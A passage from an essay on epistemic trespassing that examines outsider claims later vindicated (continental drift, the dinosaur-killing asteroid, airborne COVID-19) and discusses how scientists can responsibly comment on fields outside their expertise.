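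The paper remained in a leading journal for 13 years after the refutations, and scientists from other fields who searched only for a retraction notice during that time would have found none. A search of the same journal would have found the eight comments and the two failed replications.

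## Outside claims that were later vindicated

Outsiders are sometimes right about another field. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, told geologists that the continents had moved. A team led by a physicist and his geologist son told palaeontologists that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In 2020 physicists and engineers told the World Health Organization (WHO) that COVID-19 was spreading through the air. Specialists strongly resisted all three claims, and some of their objections were good.

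### Wegener on continental drift

Wegener had a doctorate in astronomy and was known for studying the atmosphere. In 1912 he proposed that today's continents had once formed a single landmass, which he later called Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. He expanded the idea into a book in 1915 and revised it three times before he died in 1930. Most geologists thought the continents had always been where they are now.

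Some of his evidence came from rocks and fossils. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the rocks on either side match. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum an ocean, are found only in southern Africa and South America. Geologists usually explained shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could not have sunk to the bottom. He was right about the densities, as the geologist Warren Hamilton says in *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time*.

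Wegener's best evidence concerned ancient climates. Around 280 million years ago, glaciers left traces in places now scattered over almost half the Earth, including some of its hottest deserts. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, these traces clustered around the South Pole once Wegener had put the southern continents back together, and this impressed even his critics. Ancient climates were close to his own field, and he worked on them with his father-in-law, Wladimir Köppen, a leading climatologist of the time.

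He was much weaker on what had moved the continents. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes them slightly towards the equator and that the tides drag them west. The first force is at most a few millionths of a continent's weight. If it is two millionths, a continent 3,000 km across would press on the rock in front of it with a pressure of roughly:

> 2,700 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 3,000,000 m × 0.000002 ≈ 160,000 pascals

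One of the forces Wegener proposed for moving the continents would exert a pressure of about 1.5 atmospheres, and crushing granite takes more than 1,000. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys pointed out that tides strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth's rotation within a year. Wegener also thought the continents were moving at about 250 cm a year, roughly 100 times too fast.

All these objections were sound. Geologists were also right that continents can't plough through solid ocean floor, although Wegener pictured them doing so. At a conference in New York in 1926, leading experts attacked every part of his case, and according to Discover's *Continental Drift*, many of their criticisms were valid. The president of the American Philosophical Society, William Berryman Scott, called the theory "utter, damned rot". Opinion in Germany was more divided. The physicist James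 Trefil writes that people there debated the book widely, with geophysicists generally for it and hard-rock geologists generally against.

Geologists had good reason to reject Wegener's forces, but that didn't settle whether the continents had moved. Suppose a scientist in 1926 gave drift a 5% chance, then judged the pattern of the ice ten times as probable if the continents had moved as if they had not. That would raise the probability of drift to about 34%. She then learns that nobody knows of a strong enough force. This is certain if the continents are fixed, but it has perhaps an even chance of being true if they moved, because so little was known about the Earth's interior. The missing force therefore halves the odds, which lowers the probability to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could doubt drift and still think it worth investigating. Dismissing it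 as rot would have required much stronger evidence against it.

The objection about forces soon weakened. In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who had pioneered radioactive dating, suggested that slow convection in the hot rock below could carry the continents along. Perry had used the same process to correct Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit collected much more evidence of matching rocks on either side of the Atlantic and published it in 1937. Hamilton thinks the case was powerful by then. An impartial reader of du Toit might have put the chance that the continents had moved at about even. But there was still no decisive test, and scientists remained divided, as the philosopher Henry Frankel explains in *The Continental Drift Controversy*.

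The tests of continental drift came from magnetism. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field, so old rocks record where the magnetic pole lay when they formed. In the 1950s geophysicists found that rocks from Europe and North America gave different past positions for the pole, and that most of the difference disappeared if the Atlantic had once been closed. Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it.

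In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, proposed a way to test whether the sea floor spreads from ocean ridges. The Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses direction, so a spreading floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism, mirrored on either side of a ridge. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago. If the Atlantic widens by 2.5 cm a year, the central stripe should be about 20 km wide, which a ship can measure by towing a magnetometer. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. By 1966 surveys had found clear symmetrical stripes, and within a couple of years most earth scientists accepted that the continents move.

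Philosophers disagree about how far the evidence alone explains why geologists accepted continental drift. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, rejects the common view that they accepted it once irrefutable evidence became available. Weber and Šešelja defended a more sophisticated version of that view, and Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, answered that they had ignored evidence against it. Habits of thought probably help explain why South African geologists took drift seriously decades before American ones did. They less easily explain why opinion changed so fast after 1966, when most of the geologists were the same and the main change was new data.

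### The asteroid that ended the Cretaceous

In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying limestone near Gubbio, Italy, where a layer of clay about a centimetre thick marks the end of the Cretaceous period. He wanted to know how long the clay had taken to build up. His father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is very rare in the Earth's crust but much more common in meteorites. Meteorite dust falls at a slow, steady rate, so more iridium should mean more time. The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found far more iridium than this dust could have left in any plausible length of time.

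Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published their explanation for the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous in *Science* in 1980. In rock dating from the extinction, they had found iridium at about 30 times the normal level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. They proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth and thrown up so much dust that plants could not grow, so the animals that depended on them starved.

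Before proposing an asteroid impact, the Alvarez team considered an exploding star, whose debris should have contained plutonium-244. Asaro and Michel seemed to find some, but when they repeated the whole measurement they found none, and they concluded that the first sample had been contaminated. The arsenic team needed a similar check for contamination.

The iridium also gave them the asteroid's size. In a simplified version of one of their estimates, the clay holds about 8 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre, meteorites are about half a millionth iridium, and roughly 22% of the debris spreads around the world as dust:

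> mass = (0.000000008 g/cm² × Earth's area in cm²) ÷ (0.0000005 × 0.22) ≈ 370 billion tonnes

A rock of that mass would be about 7 km across. The team made four estimates by different methods and settled on 10 km, give or take 4. Meanwhile, the Dutch palaeontologist Jan Smit had found the same excess of iridium in Spain and reached the impact idea independently. His work is much stronger support than the agreement of a scientist who had read the paper.

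Walter Alvarez specialised in the rock layers, and Asaro and Michel in the measurement. None of the four was a palaeontologist, although the claim was partly about fossils. Palaeontologists objected that many groups seemed to have dwindled long before the clay formed. In Montana, the highest known dinosaur bones lay about 3 metres below it. They also asked why crocodiles, frogs and birds had survived, and where the crater was. Other scientists thought volcanoes might have supplied the iridium, which was reasonable, especially after 1983, when researchers found iridium in particles from a Hawaiian eruption.

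Two palaeontologists, Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, showed in 1982 that the gradual decline could be an illusion. If people find an average of one fossil of a species in every 3 metres of rock, its highest known fossil will lie, on average, about 3 metres below the boundary, even if the species lived until the day of the impact. Rarer species would seem to disappear earlier still, so a sudden extinction would look like a slow one. Palaeontologists can check for this by searching harder near the boundary. Peter Ward, who studied ammonites (extinct squid relatives with coiled shells), at first found none in the last 10 metres or so of rock below the boundary at a site in Spain. More searching there and along the coast in France uncovered ammonites close to the boundary.

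Evidence for an impact built up during the 1980s as researchers found the iridium at many more sites. In 1984 they reported that quartz grains in the clay had fracture patterns known only from impacts and nuclear explosions, and that volcanoes could not easily explain. The crater was at Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico, about 180 km across and buried under a kilometre of younger rock. Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, geophysicists who had worked for Mexico's oil company, had described it at a meeting in 1981, but those searching for the crater didn't make the connection for about nine years. Dating then put the crater and the extinction at the same time, about 66 million years ago.

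The evidence that an impact occurred came sooner than the evidence that it caused the extinction. In 1980 an impartial scientist could have put the odds of an impact at about even, because a local cause could not easily explain evidence from three sites so far apart. By 1985 an impact was very likely, and after 1991 it was practically certain. Whether it caused the extinction was also a question for palaeontologists, and it was reasonable to be unsure until they had examined the last few metres of rock below the extinction level more closely.

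In 2010 an international panel of 41 scientists concluded that the impact had triggered the extinction. Some researchers still think volcanism contributed. Huge eruptions in what is now India began before the impact and continued after it. Two teams that dated the lava in 2019 disagreed about whether a major pulse of eruptions came just before the impact or most of the lava came later.

The physicist Luis Alvarez argued that an asteroid impact caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. He made it harder for palaeontologists to agree with him by insulting them, telling the *New York Times* in 1988 that they were "not very good scientists" and more like stamp collectors. A palaeontologist who judged the claim by his manners would have wrongly rejected it.

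### Airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", and called the opposite view misinformation. Its guidance was that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs and sneezes, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and through contaminated surfaces. It recognised airborne spread only during certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe.

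In July the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton replied in an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). They argued that infected people breathe out the virus in particles small enough to float across a room, and called for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding. The letter had the support of 239 scientists, who came from 32 countries according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. WHO answered that the evidence was unconvincing.

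It is hard to say who the outsiders were. Many of the letter's supporters were physicists and engineers who study air, whom a doctor in infection control would see as outsiders, but others were clinical microbiologists and epidemiologists. Most of WHO's advisers on the subject were hospital clinicians, expert in matters like wound care, as *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* points out. They were the outsiders on how small particles move through a room. The question spanned both fields, and neither group could answer all of it alone.

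#### The 5-micrometre mistake

Both WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew the line between droplets and aerosols, the particles that float, at 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A physicist can check this with a formula from the 19th century. In still air, a small particle falls at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter:

> speed = density × gravity × diameter² ÷ (18 × viscosity of air)

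The table shows roughly how long a drop of water takes to fall 1.5 metres, about the height of a person's mouth.

| Diameter (micrometres) | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds |
| 50 | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 33 minutes |
| 1 | 12 hours |

A particle just above the official limit stays airborne for about half an hour, and Morawska and Milton note that it can drift tens of metres in that time. The limit should have been closer to 100 micrometres. William Wells, who studied airborne infection with his wife Mildred, had published that figure in 1934.

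In *How did we get here* (2021), Randall, Ewing and colleagues traced the origin of the 5-micrometre figure. In the 1930s and 1940s, researchers on workplace dust suggested that only particles of 1 to 5 micrometres reach the deepest parts of the lungs, which tuberculosis must reach to infect someone. In 1962 an experiment that exposed guinea pigs to the air from a tuberculosis ward proved that the disease was airborne, and for years it was the only important disease that doctors accepted as airborne. Randall and colleagues think that public-health writers then confused the particles that reach the deep lung with those that stay in the air. They found no text that makes the connection explicitly, so this is a reconstruction, but it explains why guidelines often gave the number without a source or credited it to Wells.

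For most of history, people blamed disease on bad air. In 1910 the influential American health officer Charles Chapin argued instead that respiratory diseases spread almost entirely by close contact, and that worrying about the air would distract people from hygiene. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, describe how his view became the default. Doctors accepted a disease as airborne only when they had ruled out every other route, and took about 70 years to accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne.

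Some good evidence was overlooked. In the 1890s the German hygienist Carl Flügge's team had people rinse their mouths with harmless bacteria and then talk, cough or sneeze in a room full of culture plates. Colonies grew as far as 2 metres from the talkers, 4 metres from the coughers and 9 metres from the sneezers. In a later British version, a man gargled with bacteria and recited Shakespeare to the empty House of Commons, and colonies appeared more than 21 metres away. Yet later writers cited Flügge as showing that only large drops at close range mattered.

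#### The specialists' objections

The case against airborne spread of COVID-19 relied on patterns of infection. *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators* (2020) mainly argued that people with the disease infected only 3% to 10% of those they lived with, and that each infected an average of 2.2 to 2.7 other people, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, which is airborne.

Neither reason was strong. Jimenez and colleagues point out that lung tuberculosis spreads only through the air but is less contagious than COVID-19. Measles is airborne and spreads very easily, but not every airborne disease does.

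Specialists also argued that the virus spread by droplets because infections happened mostly between people who were close together. But airborne spread would produce the same pattern, since floating particles are most concentrated near the person breathing them out. Health authorities also mostly traced people who had spent at least 15 minutes within 2 metres of a patient, as *Risk of SARS-CoV-2 transmission by aerosols, the rational use of masks* (2020) mentions, so they would have found few infections elsewhere. The likelihood ratio of the close-range pattern, for droplets over airborne spread, was therefore close to 1.

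Better evidence came from two American hospitals, where 421 staff had been exposed to two patients whom nobody at first suspected of having COVID-19. *Investigation of nosocomial SARS-CoV-2 transmission from two patients to healthcare workers* reported that only eight staff caught it, all after close contact without enough protection. A disease that spread easily across a ward should have infected more. But patients differ enormously in how much virus they breathe out, so two patients couldn't show much about others. A modelling study, *Aerosol persistence in relation to possible transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, also concluded that aerosols were not a very efficient route, although they could spread the virus in badly ventilated rooms.

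Critics rightly objected that the evidence for airborne transmission was incomplete. Morawska and Milton acknowledged this but said the evidence for droplets and surfaces was just as incomplete, which seems to have been true. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* examined an article in which members of WHO's advisory committee called droplets and contact the main route. The members cited as evidence an outbreak in one family, one hospital patient whose air samples contained no virus, and one flight on which nobody fell ill. Specialists also had a practical worry, because respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out small particles, were scarce and uncomfortable to wear for long.

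Some of the arguments for airborne spread were poor as well. In June 2020, *Identifying airborne transmission as the dominant route for the spread of COVID-19*, a paper by atmospheric chemists, based its conclusion largely on infection trends that seemed to change when governments required face coverings. Many other things changed in the same weeks, and dozens of researchers asked the journal to retract the paper. Its conclusion may well be right, but the paper gave careful readers at the time very little evidence for it.

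#### What changed people's minds

The most important outbreaks were ones that droplets could not easily explain. In a poorly ventilated restaurant in China, one diner's infection spread to people at other tables, and video showed no contact between them. At a choir practice in the United States, one singer probably infected 53 of the 61 people present. Doubters answered that singers stand close together and spray a lot of droplets. That could explain one choir, but the argument became harder to make as such cases multiplied. In quarantine hotels, people caught the virus from guests they had never shared a room with. Hospital staff caught it while wearing surgical masks and eye protection.

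Experiments supplied evidence for the steps in airborne transmission. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang, Prather and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies in which infected animals passed the virus to others through the air, in set-ups that excluded both contact and large droplets. Other researchers had recovered infectious virus from floating particles.

WHO was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. It began promoting ventilation in November 2020, a measure that makes little sense against droplets that fall to the floor, but did not accept that aerosols were important until 30 April 2021. In December 2021 it stated clearly, on one page of its website, that the virus was airborne at short and long range. The CDC posted a statement accepting airborne spread in September 2020, took it down three days later, and accepted the point in May 2021.

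WHO and four other public-health agencies agreed on new terms in WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024). The report drops the 5-micrometre limit and calls all the particles an infected person breathes out "infectious respiratory particles", whatever their size. They can infect by "airborne transmission", when somebody inhales them at any distance, or by "direct deposition", when they land on the mouth, nose or eyes. Morawska and Milton both sat on the expert group, and one of its chairs was Yuguo Li, an engineer who had helped write the 2020 letter.

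The change was partly in vocabulary. WHO says the new terms don't mean hospitals should use full airborne precautions for every disease that can spread this way, because of the cost and the effect on poorer countries. Some of the experts still disagreed about the science at the end.

The winning side wrote most of the history of this dispute. Linsey Marr and Jose-Luis Jimenez helped to formulate the letter and co-wrote the two historical papers and the 2021 review. The physics is easy to check, and the dates are public. Their explanation of why the specialists resisted deserves more caution. So does the claim that most COVID-19 spreads through the air, because nobody has measured the share of infections by each route well enough.

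In March 2020 an impartial scientist should have been unsure how COVID-19 spread. There was little direct evidence for any route, so WHO had no basis for stating as fact that the virus was not airborne. By July the same scientist should have thought it more likely than not that airborne spread mattered, especially indoors. Opening a window is easy, so it would have been worth doing even if she gave airborne spread only a one in five chance. Closing a hospital ward to fit special ventilation would have needed better evidence. By the middle of 2021 there was enough evidence to accept that airborne spread was important.

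### Could a reader have told the cases apart?

The table compares these three claims with the four from the previous section, using only what a careful reader could have seen during each dispute.

| Claim | New kind of evidence? | Specialist on the team? | Prediction others could test? | Response to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin: a young Earth | No, a calculation from known measurements | No geologist | None that anyone could test then | Answered a weaker version of Perry's argument |
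| Pauling: vitamin C for cancer | No, a comparison with old hospital records | Yes, a surgeon | Yes, and it failed in 1979 and 1985 | Added a new condition after each failed trial |
| Cold fusion | Heat measurements, contradicted by the neutrons | Electrochemists, but no nuclear physicist | Yes, and it failed within months | Appealed to an unknown nuclear process |
| Arsenic in DNA | Yes, but from poorly purified DNA | Experts on arsenic and microbes, but not on DNA chemistry | Yes, and it failed in 2012 | Replied in print, but published no test on purer DNA |
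| Wegener: continental drift | A new map of ancient climates | No geologist | Yes, but nobody could yet measure the movement | Revised his book and admitted he had no good force |
| Alvarez team: asteroid impact | Yes, iridium | A geologist, but no palaeontologist | Yes, and it passed within a few years | Tested a rival explanation, though Luis insulted his critics |
| Airborne COVID-19 | Yes, the physics of exhaled particles and reconstructed outbreaks | Yes, doctors and microbiologists | Yes, and it passed within about a year | Admitted that the evidence was incomplete |

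Seven cases cannot prove a rule, especially when they were chosen because they became famous. Anyone filling in the table also knows who turned out to be right, which makes it easy to describe a wrong scientist's reply as an excuse and a right one's as an honest admission. A palaeontologist filling in the table in 1985 might have written a much less favourable entry for Alvarez.

Whether a team included a specialist is a poor guide to whether its claim held up. Pauling worked with one and was wrong, while Wegener had none and was right. It may matter more which specialist is missing. The cold fusion and arsenic papers both went wrong on the part of the question that nobody on the team knew well. Critics of the Alvarez team attacked the part about fossils, where the team was weakest, but the claim survived.

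Most of the wrong claims also made testable predictions, so the results of the tests are what separate them from the vindicated ones. Those results usually came quickly. Cold fusion was in serious trouble within about two months, and the arsenic claim had failed two direct tests within 20 months of publication. Outsiders who could wait that long before taking a side would have avoided both mistakes.

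Kelvin's and Wegener's claims are the hardest pair to tell apart, because nobody could test either one directly for decades. Both men relied on an untested idea about the Earth's interior, and both ideas were wrong. But Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age depended entirely on his idea. Wegener's evidence included traces of ancient ice, which would have clustered around the South Pole on his map of the joined continents even if nobody had proposed a force that moved the continents.

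## Speaking about another field

Suppose the biologist studies the heart. After she publishes her result, a journalist phones the physicist who measured the carbon-14 to ask what the finding means for patients. He says, "The heart renews itself, so damaged hearts can heal." He knows how old the DNA is, but he has never studied hearts.

He could have held this opinion for years without hurting anybody, but now that he has told it to a journalist, patients may act on it.

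### Why listeners can't protect themselves

Under Ballantyne's principle, people who know they lack another field's evidence or skills should lower their confidence. This concerns the physicist's own beliefs, so it would apply even if he never spoke to anyone. DiPaolo (2022) argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are. Readers trust the physicist because he is a scientist who worked on the study. They lack the knowledge to tell that his expertise supports what he says about carbon-14 but not what he says about patients.

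Suppose a physicist is right 95% of the time about carbon-14 and 55% of the time about medicine, and he says that damaged hearts can heal. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of this, and who trusts him as much on medicine as on carbon-14, will become 95% sure. She should be only 55% sure. The same claim from a stranger would hardly have changed her mind, so the physicist's good work on carbon-14 is part of what misleads her.

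DiPaolo wants an account of what is wrong with trespassing that also covers people who don't realise they are doing it. Ballantyne's principle applies to people who recognise what they lack, so it doesn't cover a physicist who has never considered what he lacks. DiPaolo also thinks the explanation should depend on the trespasser being an expert, and should show why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others. An explanation based on abuse of authority can do both. An engineer who lectures the family about politics at dinner does little harm, because nobody there treats an engineering degree as a reason to believe the lecture.

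A scientist can break one of these rules without breaking the other. If the physicist is certain that hearts heal but tells no one, he is overconfident but has misled nobody. If he thinks it only slightly more likely than not, his belief may be reasonable, but telling the journalist as a fact that hearts heal still misleads her readers.

On this account, he can also speak more freely to some people than to others. If he tells the biologist over coffee that damaged hearts can heal, she will correct him. But other physicists know that he does careful work and collaborates with biologists, so they may mistake his opinion about hearts for inside information.

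*Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, quotes one who was troubled by colleagues who move between subjects without saying which ones they know, because they then lose credibility even on the subjects they do know. But the interviewees found it hard to say how far anyone's expertise extends. A doctorate separates a scientist from a well-read layperson, but it doesn't show where one speciality ends and another begins. Some thought their training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson and less than a specialist. This seems right, but it is hard to convey in an interview.

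### Saying that you are not an expert

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposed a rule for experts who make claims outside their field. If listeners are likely to take those claims as expert testimony, or could reasonably do so, the experts should indicate that the claims are not expert testimony. Gerken argues that it is wrong to put people in a position where they are likely to form false beliefs if you could easily have avoided it. Satta (2022) quotes and criticises the rule in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*. In one of Gerken's examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming and asks her how it affects marine life. She specialises in the composition of the atmosphere, so she should start by saying that the question is outside her expertise.

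Satta points out that the rule is ambiguous. A disclaimer might make the claim acceptable, as getting permission makes it acceptable to walk across someone's land. Or it might only make a wrong less serious, as when a driver who flees an accident calls an ambulance. Satta finds the rule sensible for the meteorologist, but he argues that expert witnesses in court should not make claims outside their field that would normally require an expert, even with a disclaimer.

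He illustrates the danger with a case from Texas. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face, and a jury later convicted him of attempted murder. The law required an act that could have caused death, and saliva doesn't transmit HIV. Four people testified as experts on the virus. A professor who directed HIV research testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown transmission by saliva. The prosecution's witnesses included a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon whose knowledge of AIDS came largely from their own reading, and both said that spitting could infect someone. An appeals court upheld the verdict on the grounds that the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said spitting could transmit the virus.

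The surgeon had admitted in court that she had no formal training in infectious diseases, so the jurors heard a disclaimer of sorts and convicted anyway. This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than it looks, because the prosecution also called an infectious-disease doctor, who said the risk was low but not zero, and the jury might have convicted on his testimony alone.

Satta thinks disclaimers fail in court for two reasons. After hours of testimony, jurors will more easily remember that a witness was an expert than which of her statements came with a disclaimer. And a judge is supposed to let only qualified people give expert testimony on a subject, so letting her continue suggests that she is qualified despite her disclaimer.

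His second reason probably applies to some of a scientist's ordinary work. An editor who asks the biologist to review a manuscript, or a minister who appoints her to an advisory panel, has vouched for her in advance. If she can't judge a manuscript's statistics, she should leave them out of her verdict and tell the editor to find someone who can.

### When silence costs more

Scientists can also do harm by never speaking about other fields. Physicists and engineers said in 2020, before the WHO did, that COVID-19 spread through the air, and people could have opened windows sooner if officials had listened. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some important discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers, and that people given that label are sometimes reliable sources. Such successes may be rare, but they would be lost if all scientists kept to their own fields.

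In *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (May 2020), Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu argue that experts from other fields sometimes have a duty to question what specialists recommend. Levy usually tells outsiders to defer, because a consensus deserves deference when people with many different skills have spent years trying to find fault with it. Climate science has been through this, but research on the new coronavirus had not. If epidemiologists agreed after a few months, it might have been because of groupthink or because doubters kept quiet.

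Levy and Savulescu set two conditions for speaking about another field. The matter must be unsettled, so outsiders should still defer to experts on vaccines and on whether the climate is warming. Outsiders must also contribute what they know from their own field and leave questions specific to epidemiology to epidemiologists.

Their main example is a value judgment. The models behind British policy counted every life equally, but many ethicists prefer to count the years of life that a policy saves. Suppose one policy saves 1,000 people who would each live another 10 years, and another saves 400 people who would each live another 40. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (16,000 against 10,000). Epidemiologists can estimate these figures but have no special skill in choosing between them. Economists could likewise speak about the recession, and teachers about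 online lessons. Levy similarly argues that someone who can judge claims about the evolution of viruses usually can't judge whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its harms. So a virologist who goes on television to demand a lockdown may be trespassing as well.

These conditions are reasonable but hard to keep. Levy and Savulescu themselves call it plausible that the virus kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than the leading British modellers assumed, which is a judgement for epidemiologists to make. Levy and Savulescu could reply that some highly qualified researchers were saying similar things, and that people in many disciplines can criticise a mathematical model. But finding a fault in a model's equations is different from deciding what death rate to put into it.

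The physicist's remark about hearts meets neither condition. He has no expertise in how hearts heal, and specialists have studied the question for decades. The question wasn't urgent either, so he could have called a cardiologist before answering.

### Five ways to say it

He could also have said something more careful. The table rewrites "The heart renews itself, so damaged hearts can heal" in five ways.

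| Form | What the physicist could say |
|---|---|
| Conditional claim | "If the biologists are right that this DNA came only from heart muscle cells, then some of those cells contain DNA that formed after birth." |
| State of the debate | "Most specialists think the heart replaces its muscle cells very slowly, and they are still working out whether doctors could speed that up." |
| Statement of competence | "I can tell you how old the DNA is. You'd have to ask a cardiologist whether that helps patients." |
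| Question (to the biologist) | "Does new DNA always mean a new cell?" |
| Joint statement with a cardiologist | "The heart makes some new muscle cells, but too slowly to repair the damage from a heart attack." |

In the conditional claim, the biologists are responsible for the "if", and the physicist only for the step from it to the conclusion. This works because that step is a carbon-14 measurement, which is within the physicist's expertise. "If heart cells renew, then damaged hearts can heal" has the same grammar, but there the step is a doubtful claim about cardiology.

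A scientist can pass on specialists' conclusions without judging them by reporting the state of the debate. Satta doesn't count accepting someone else's testimony as trespassing, so a family doctor isn't trespassing when she tells parents that vaccines don't cause autism, even though she isn't an epidemiologist. The speaker has to know what specialists think, preferably from a recent review. If they disagree, the speaker should describe both views and not invent a compromise. Levy and Savulescu imagine two doctors who disagree about whether to give a patient antibiotics but agree that half a dose would be worse than either a full dose or none.

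Scientists describing their competence in another field should say what they do know and who could answer the rest. If they say only "I'm no expert," they may sound modest, and readers may trust them more because of it.

Asking questions takes the least expertise. Ballantyne remarks that Socrates could show that the leading men of Athens contradicted themselves without trespassing on their subjects, since noticing an inconsistency may not take special knowledge. The physicist's question is a good one because heart muscle cells can copy their DNA without dividing. The biologist has to allow for that, and she can tell him how she did. But a question put to the public can imply an accusation. "Why won't cardiologists tell patients that their hearts can heal?" assumes that hearts can heal and that cardiologists are hiding it.

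The sentence written with a specialist is the most useful in the table because it is the only one that tells patients what they wanted to know. The co-author has to know the part of the question that the others don't. The cold fusion chemists showed the need for this when they worked without a nuclear physicist. For a claim about patients, the co-author should be a cardiologist rather than a second biologist who studies heart cells in a dish. The cardiologist must also be free to delete the sentence.

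### Do audiences notice disclaimers?

The closest evidence is about caveats on findings, such as a warning that a study can't show cause and effect, rather than statements about what the speaker knows. Scientists may leave caveats out because they expect journalists to lose interest. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found caveats in 14% of 428 causal claims that press releases made from correlational research. Newspapers and other outlets covered 63% of the claims with a caveat and 47% of those without. For health advice, they covered 48% with a caveat and 56% without, but that difference could easily be chance. This doesn't show that caveats attract journalists, because the studies with caveats may have been more newsworthy in other ways.

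*Claims of causality in health news* describes a randomised trial, which is better evidence. It concluded that clear caveats in a press release can carry through to news stories, and even to headlines, and are unlikely to make journalists less interested. So the physicist probably won't lose his place in the article by including caveats.

Readers may forget a caveat even when it reaches them. Martire (2023), in *In What Way Are You Qualified?*, lists experts' tendency to stray outside their area as one of the weak points in how non-experts judge witnesses. The paper examines the comedy *My Cousin Vinny*, in which a former mechanic testifies at a murder trial. She agrees that her experience doesn't make her an expert on tyre marks, and the court accepts her as an expert on cars in general. She then states as fact which car made the tyre marks. She is right, and she explains her reasoning well,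 but few viewers probably remember that she had just agreed she wasn't an expert on tyre marks.

With the invented numbers used earlier, readers who noticed the physicist's disclaimer and took it fully into account would be 55% sure that damaged hearts can heal. If only half of the journalist's readers did so, the other half would still be 95% sure. The average would be 75%, so the disclaimer would have removed only half of the error.

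A scientist speaking about another field can do better than a disclaimer by putting the limit into the claim itself. An editor who is short of space can cut "I'm not a cardiologist, but" and print the rest of the sentence. If a physicist says only that some heart muscle cells contain DNA that formed after birth, the quote contains no promise to patients, even without the disclaimer. *Claims of causality in health news* recommends something similar for headlines, with "may cause" for most correlational findings and "can cause" for most experimental ones, so that people who see only the headline still get the distinction.
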